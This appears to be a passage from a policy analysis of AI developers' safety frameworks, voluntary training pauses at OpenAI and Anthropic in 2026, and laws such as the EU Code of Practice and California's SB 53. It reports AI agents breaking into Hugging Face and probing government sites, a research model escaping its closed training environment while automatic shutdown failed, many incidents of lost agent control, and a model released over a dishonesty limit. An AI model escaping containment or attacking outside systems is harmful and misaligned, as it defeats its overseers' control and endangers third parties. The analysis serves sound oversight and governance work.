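| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A decision to raise its own standards | No |
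| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve | Weak filters | Not explicitly |

### What made OpenAI stop?

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon allowed code execution again through a restricted route, then decided case by case what else could resume. No published threshold required the halt, because OpenAI's framework called for safeguards during development only at the Critical level, and the company had not yet rated any model Critical.

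On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them by attacking them, and extend its monitoring. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks. Shepparton News reported that OpenAI did not answer questions about when the pause began. OpenAI described the two weeks as over in its announcement, so the pause must have started by 4 August, at least three days before the company determined that Astra might have crossed the threshold. The incident is therefore the more likely cause, although researchers may have seen worrying results before OpenAI reached a formal conclusion.

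The threshold had a clearer effect on Astra itself. On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" critical abilities in the model and was pausing some work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for any model rated Critical, and the company applied its strictest security rules without waiting for proof that Astra had those abilities. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until staff could move them into environments that met the new rules, starting with safety research.

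This is close to how a safety framework is supposed to work. OpenAI had described a danger in advance, saw signs of it, and stopped the work it couldn't yet protect. But it wrote the detailed security rules after seeing the evidence, and it decided itself when a workload met them. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had launched by 11 September, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) described heavy demand for it. At most five weeks passed between the first public warning and the launch. OpenAI may well have built adequate safeguards in that time, but outsiders can't check this against a standard of "sufficiently minimized".

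The September pause was broader. A research model had gained limited internet access from a training environment that should have been closed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools. OpenAI abandoned the training run involved and planned a new one with more alignment measures. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that the pause did not affect ChatGPT or OpenAI's service for developers. The pause therefore didn't test whether OpenAI would withdraw a product already in use.

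The incident tested OpenAI's August rule, which gives staff 30 minutes to clear a top-priority alarm or pause. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and someone acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, according to TechSpot, and staff took about two and a half more hours to end the run by hand. If the August rule covered this alarm, OpenAI missed its deadline by about two hours. The rule was barely a month old, and OpenAI has since rebuilt its shutdown system, but the delay shows that a company may fail to stop on time even when it wants to.

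It is unclear whether the framework required the September pause. If the research model was at the Critical level, its escape was good evidence that the safeguards were inadequate, so OpenAI had to improve them before continuing. But OpenAI linked the pause to the incident, not to a threshold.

OpenAI's thresholds concern what a model is able to do, but most of its stops happened because a model had done something harmful or unexpected, or because a barrier had failed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes another example. During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour,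 so a developer must also be able to pause or roll back.

That is a good argument for letting executives stop when no threshold has been crossed, but not for letting them continue after one has. A framework could also count incidents as triggers, for example by requiring a pause whenever a model gets out of a closed environment. An outsider could check such a rule more easily than a threshold based on "meaningful" help.

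### How much has Anthropic held back?

Anthropic offers its most capable model in two versions, Fable and Mythos, which share the same underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026). Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's policy requires part of this arrangement, because the company has promised to maintain its protections against chemical and biological weapons. The promise doesn't cover cyberattacks, so the cybersecurity restrictions are voluntary.

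Anthropic's delay to its next model was more clearly voluntary. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that Anthropic decided to require better alignment and security "than we had at that time", so it moved the start of pretraining from November to January, mainly to protect its model weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment.

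Nobody could have predicted the training delay from Anthropic's policy. Neither of the company's two remaining written promises to delay explains it, since both depend on its competitors and on its threshold for AI research. Anthropic also changed its position several times while the same version of the policy was in force. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that when OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. By late September, 北京商报 was reporting that Anthropic had paused non-essential training and frozen the settings of some training environments after incidents of its own. Amodei had called for a slowdown that month, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, explains that the November essay followed up on that call.

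Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, instead asked how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

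A six-week pause can delay dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks because only pretraining stops. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, so the run that starts in January will presumably be better than the one they would have started in November. Six weeks of security work could still achieve Anthropic's stated aim of having better protection ready before the new model exists, even if the capabilities arrive almost on schedule. Outsiders can't easily judge whether it will, because Anthropic has announced the month in which it will restart but no level of security that it must reach first.

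Anthropic's other new rule may slow progress more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. The wait repeats with every new model, so the delays add up. Lifland estimates that if the rule stayed in place while AI sped up its own development, it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model and found that the 14-day rule would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is modest because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei wrote that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, and 37 days is about a tenth of a year.

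Anthropic's hold on general releases is the closest of its November measures to an ordinary halt commitment. It lasts until Anthropic improves a named safeguard, the filters against misuse. Outsiders could check the hold if Anthropic published how often attackers get past the filters now and how low that rate has to go.

### Stronger safeguards and doubtful releases

A company that expects a model to reach a threshold can avoid a halt by strengthening its safeguards early. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that a model would help people make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar approach to cybersecurity that December. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg item, that the company was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk. OpenAI was training the models to respond safely to harmful requests, adding several layers of protection,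 and setting up a council of outside security specialists.

If OpenAI assumes that each new model is dangerous enough to need the safeguards, it avoids the hardest problem with vague thresholds, which is deciding exactly when help becomes "meaningful". This approach works only if the company knows how to build the safeguards and can afford them.

Companies have also released models when compliance was in doubt. xAI released a coding model that exceeded the company's limit for dishonesty, according to a figure xAI itself published. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 after judging, on evidence it called uncomfortably subjective, that the model was below a threshold for automating research. It dropped that threshold less than three weeks later. Anthropic's case is less serious than xAI's because Anthropic gave reasons for judging that it had complied.

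These few cases suggest that companies respond to thresholds most reliably when they can build the necessary safeguards within weeks. For Astra and for Anthropic's weapons protections, the company could build the safeguards and then release the model. No leading developer is publicly known to have given up a finished model, or stopped for many months, because it couldn't meet a safeguard threshold.

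### Does a voluntary pause make a written promise more credible?

The pauses weaken one argument against promising to halt, which is that stopping alone would put a company out of the race. OpenAI paused training twice in three months and launched Astra in between. Anthropic expects to lose at least six weeks on its next model and has not suggested that it will drop out. If Lifland is right that the delay sets progress back by only a few days, a short pause hurts a company even less than its length suggests. Companies that can stop for several weeks by choice and stay in the race could also promise to stop for that long when a model crosses a threshold. But we can't tell from the events of 2026 whether a company would survive a pause of several years, which Karnofsky feared under Anthropic's old policy.

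The pauses are weaker evidence that a company would keep a promise to halt when its executives wanted to carry on. A halt commitment matters most in that situation, but in each of these cases the executives had decided that stopping was the better course.

Outsiders also hear mostly about the times when a company stopped. Suppose safeguards fell short ten times in a year and the company paused after three. The public would read about three responsible decisions and might never learn about the other seven cases. Clear thresholds and published test results would let people count the cases where the company didn't pause as well.

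Outside pressure makes OpenAI's motives harder to judge. Siddiqui describes warnings from former researchers and resignations before the September pause, and TechSpot mentions a Senate investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, notes that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing more incidents. OpenAI had good safety reasons to stop, but it also had public-image reasons, which may be weaker next time. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of willingness to stop, because the company gave up time without an incident to answer for.

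In September, OpenAI said publicly that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again. The people who decide when they are confident are the same people who want to train the model. This was also true of the written promises, but a framework can at least specify in advance what evidence is needed. The Astra case suggests that written frameworks make some difference. OpenAI had defined the Critical level before it had a model that could reach it, so it had to tell the public that Astra had reached that level, and critics could ask what safeguards it had added.

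The safety documentation that OpenAI called for in September would go further than a voluntary pause. If the company had to produce it before continuing a training run, it would need to justify continuing, rather than continue by default until it found a reason to stop.

### Would the companies stop together?

In mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind were open to a joint pause, but it would require companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time and verify that the others had stopped. Because they would have to stop together, one refusal could block the pause. If six developers each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all six would agree would be only about 26% (0.8^6). Real decisions wouldn't be independent. Each company that agreed would make it easier for the next to agree, but one that was determined to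 continue could also persuade several others to do so.

OpenAI's pauses show that companies are far from being able to verify one another's. The September pause began on the 20th, and OpenAI announced it on the 25th. OpenAI later gave 1 October as the end date, but it did not say it had resumed training until 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival relying on public announcements could have thought OpenAI was still paused three weeks after it had restarted. Amodei has proposed giving outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, and Lifland supports this. Such evaluators would help because they could confirm from inside the company that a training run had stopped.

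The condition about China depends on governments. Condon reports that President Trump and President Xi agreed in September to share information on AI dangers, but that Trump also said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Amodei says a pause is undesirable as well as infeasible, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic can consistently endorse having the option to pause while its chief executive argues against using it, but his position makes the endorsement less credible.

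OpenAI has shown some interest in a coordinated slowdown since the summer. Siddiqui, citing Bloomberg, reports that in September Sam Altman discussed with staff the possibility of coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, though agreement might be difficult. TechSpot adds that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed combining collective action by companies with government measures to change incentives and make monitoring easier. It promised concrete proposals for slowing development "soon". Altman and Brockman's November idea of shared limits on capability is more specific, but someone would still have to set the limits and check them.

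Lifland would reverse the order, with AI research pausing as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and negotiations following. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. He thinks an international agreement is probably necessary because making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China.

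Lifland's plan and the companies' offers rest on opposite guesses about how rivals would react if someone stopped first. Lifland thinks a pause could persuade rivals to negotiate, while Karnofsky expects some of them to use it to catch up. The 2026 pauses were too short and too limited to show which guess is right. The one quick reaction on record, Anthropic's statement in August that it did not need to slow down, fits Karnofsky's view a little better. However, Anthropic announced a delay of its own three months later.

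## Do laws make thresholds and promises to stop binding?

In most of the pauses of 2026, executives stopped voluntarily. Two sets of laws now limit their freedom to choose. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own safety framework. Since August, the European Union has been able to fine developers, examine their models and keep those models off the European market.

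The EU's rules come close to the Seoul pledge, although each company still initially decides what risk is acceptable. California's law doesn't require any particular threshold or a halt, and holds a company only to what it chose to write in its safety framework.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Measurable levels for each major risk, chosen and justified by the company | A description of how the company defines and assesses its thresholds |
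| Stopping deployment | Required if the company finds the risk unacceptable | Required only if the company's framework promises it |
| Stopping development | Same promise, but the underlying law may not cover unreleased models | Required only if the company's framework promises it |
| Changing the framework | Reasons in a changelog, and a copy to the regulator within five business days | New text and reasons published within 30 days |
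| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, for breaking the AI Act | $1 million per violation |

### What does the EU's Code of Practice require?

The EU's AI Act places general duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk". According to the reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, these are models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, plus any others the European Commission designates. Companies can show they meet these duties by following a voluntary code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the code's rules on safety and security.

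Measure 4.1 of the Code requires signatories to set thresholds for each systemic risk, in the form of measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Signatories must also justify why their use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable. Most published frameworks contain little such justification.

The company then adds a safety margin, because tests can miss dangerous abilities and attackers can get around safeguards. Suppose a company considers a risk acceptable if fewer than 1% of jailbreaks succeed, but its earlier tests found only half the weaknesses that attackers later used. A sensible margin would require a measured success rate below 0.5%. No framework in SaferAI's review is this detailed about misuse.

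The "measurable" requirement may still prove weak. Samwald and colleagues let companies express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical". A company could argue that "meaningful" help to a novice is measurable because its experts can assess it, and the regulator would have to decide whether to accept that argument.

Under Measure 4.2, the halt commitment, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, signatories must reduce them to an acceptable level before they proceed. That could mean withholding or restricting the model, or withdrawing one already on the market, "as necessary".

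This is firmer than the Seoul text because it has no phrase like "in the extreme" limiting the promise to the worst cases, and because it covers de-deployment, which the Seoul text omits.

Measure 4.2 is also hard to reconcile with the competitor clauses in some frameworks, because it requires a company to judge whether the risks from its own model are acceptable. OpenAI's clause lets it lower its safeguards after a rival does, provided this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. If the rival's model had already made the overall risk very high, a model could pass OpenAI's test and still fail the Code's. The Code does make one allowance for other companies' models. It exempts a model from the security rules if the model is less capable than one that anybody can download, which resembles Google DeepMind's clause on theft.

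Under the Code, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, as it does under the Seoul pledge. METR's sample framework, which is based on the Code, also leaves that judgement to the company. Unlike the pledge, the Code requires signatories to show their reasoning to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. They must give it an unredacted copy of their framework and, before releasing a model, a report that justifies in detail why they accept its risks and states the conditions under which that justification would fail. At least once a year, they must also review whether they followed their framework and record any instances where they didn't.

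OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the AI Act, but it can propose its own way to comply. Mistral has published no safety framework, but as a signatory it would have to give one to the AI Office for any model that poses systemic risk, even if the public never saw the full text.

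### What can the EU enforce?

The Commission's powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the regulator starts by requesting information and can fine a company that fails to respond or gives misleading answers. If the information is insufficient, or a panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself and demand access to it, including its source code.

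The Commission can also restrict access to the European market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could therefore be fined up to €900 million. These fines are for breaking the Act, since the Code is voluntary. Following the Code helps a company show that it complies with the Act, but Samwald and colleagues specify that it isn't conclusive evidence.

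Unlike the Seoul pledge, EU law gives an outside body the power to reject a company's judgement and take its model off the market, but the AI Office has so far mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that report, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

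The regulator also has few people to check the companies' reasoning. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the regulator's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. That may be enough to examine a few models closely, but probably not to repeat the safety tests of every large developer.

It is less clear whether the EU could enforce a halt to development. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and that its duties fall on companies that place a model on the market. A company could argue that the Act doesn't cover an experimental model it never intended to release, however dangerous the model is.

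The models that broke into Hugging Face were in this position, and legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers them. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI had to report that incident but that companies may not have to report future ones. The Code supports a broad reading of the Act, because its signatories agree to manage risks throughout development, including before release. But the Code is voluntary and meant to help companies follow the Act, so it can't extend what the Act covers. The EU therefore has a much firmer legal basis for enforcing the promise not to deploy than for enforcing the promise not to develop.

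### What does California's law enforce?

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the framework must disclose, among other things, how the company defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk.

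A company could satisfy that requirement with a very high or very vague threshold. It must also describe its safeguards, but the law doesn't specify how strong they must be or require the company to stop if they are too weak.

SB 53 matters for the Seoul pledge because it makes it illegal for a company to break its own framework. An analysis by the California Legislature lists this among the violations, which carry a penalty of up to $1 million each. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, according to PolicyRisk, a service that summarises legislation. A company also may not misstate its compliance, except in reasonable statements made in good faith.

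The legal force of a halt commitment therefore depends on its wording. Microsoft has taken on more legal risk than xAI by making a stronger commitment. California could sue Microsoft for failing to pause after promising that it "will pause". xAI says only that it "may" shut a system down, so it wouldn't break its promise by leaving the system running.

A company can also rewrite its framework. If the change is material, the company must publish the new text and a short justification within 30 days, but it doesn't have to wait before applying the change. It could loosen a threshold on 1 March, release a model under it on 2 March, and publish its reasons on 31 March. A weak justification would probably be legal, though the attorney general could challenge a false one.

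Before passing the bill, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception, according to a later analysis by the California Legislature. They also dropped a requirement to publish risk assessments of models that companies use internally. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries instead, so the state may learn that an unreleased model is dangerous without the public knowing.

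In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI encouraged California to treat developers as compliant with state rules once they signed a parallel framework such as the EU Code, or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The Code is stricter than SB 53, so this could have raised standards, but only if someone checked that companies kept to what they had signed.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. The version that legislators first passed would have banned the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. In 2024, California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a comparable ban.

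Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that it is modelled on the California and New York laws. It adds yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can punish a company for ignoring its safety framework, but the law does little to help the state find out when this happens. An auditor with access to internal test results could discover a missed threshold that neither the public nor the state would otherwise hear about. But the auditor would still be checking the company against its own standards, and a vague threshold is as hard to audit as it is to enforce.

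### Has a company broken its framework?

In February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity, and the Midas Project argued that the framework called for protection against misaligned behaviour at that level.

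According to Fortune, OpenAI argued that the wording was ambiguous. It read the wording as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and it did not think this one could. The company said it was confident it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the state has not publicly announced a penalty.

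The dispute shows how ambiguous wording protects a company, whichever side is right. To prove a violation, the state would first have to persuade a court to accept its reading of a document that OpenAI wrote and can revise.

xAI's breach of its limit on dishonesty was much clearer, but it happened in August 2025, before SB 53 took effect. If xAI did the same thing today, California would have an exact number to point to, and the company would presumably reply that it had never firmly promised to apply it.

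The first major lawsuit by a state over a frontier developer's safety practices relies on older law. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Neither the caption nor the opening allegations cite SB 53. The attorney general mainly accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and endangering people by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but also alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

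OpenAI's framework might have been a poor basis for the case anyway. Its rule on safeguards during development didn't yet apply to any model when the attack happened, so the company could have endangered the public without breaking it. The state may still be able to use a breach of SB 53 to support its case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones.

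Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents. If a court counted 80 incidents once per defendant, the penalty would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). The total could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement separately.

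The state is also seeking court orders, which could matter more than the money. A judge could forbid OpenAI from running certain tests without specified safeguards, which would be closer to a binding halt commitment than anything in SB 53. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major developer has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

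### Does liability make companies promise less?

If a state can fine a company for breaking a firm promise but not a vague one, the company's lawyers will prefer vague promises. Laws like SB 53 could therefore weaken safety frameworks.

The timing suggests that this wasn't the main cause of the changes so far. Google DeepMind had softened its promise to halt by February 2025, OpenAI added its competitor clause that April, and xAI changed "would" to "may" by August, all before California's governor signed SB 53 in late September. The companies may have seen regulation coming, since the bill and the EU Code were both in preparation that year, but competition would explain the same changes even if they hadn't.

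Microsoft is a counterexample. It revised its framework in 2026, after the law took effect, and kept the words "will pause". But the promise exposes Microsoft to fairly little risk because its trigger is so loose. A careful lawyer would probably recommend combining a firm verb with a loose trigger in this way.

Anthropic is the most informative case. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Two months later, it removed the promise to pause from the voluntary policy. Separating the documents should already have eased most of any fear of penalties under SB 53, so the sequence fits better with Anthropic's explanation that a pause by one company would do little good.

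The separation doesn't fully protect Anthropic. SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. A promise to pause that Anthropic's leaders no longer expected to keep could have become a legal problem even in a voluntary document. If that risk contributed to the decision, the law pushed the company to be more honest by dropping a promise it was unlikely to keep.

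SB 53 has also widened what Anthropic formally covers, since the compliance framework applies to much smaller disasters than the voluntary policy does.

But a company with two documents can put its ambitious promises where they are hardest to enforce. OpenAI also has a separate document on its legal duties, and it announced its strictest new training rules outside its formal framework. Until it moves those rules into the framework, California would have a harder time punishing OpenAI for dropping them.

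The size of the fine also matters. If a company thought there was a 20% chance that it would one day break a firm promise to pause, and expected a single $1 million fine if it did, the promise would cost it $200,000 on average. A large developer would be unlikely to weaken its framework to save $200,000, or to stop training for six weeks to avoid a $1 million fine, because both amounts are small to it.

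A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover might persuade a company to stop, but it would also give the company a much stronger reason to avoid committing itself. The EU's demand for measurable tiers is therefore especially important, because a company that follows the Code can't lower its legal risk simply by leaving the thresholds out. It can still set them too high, and the AI Office would then have to be willing to reject them.
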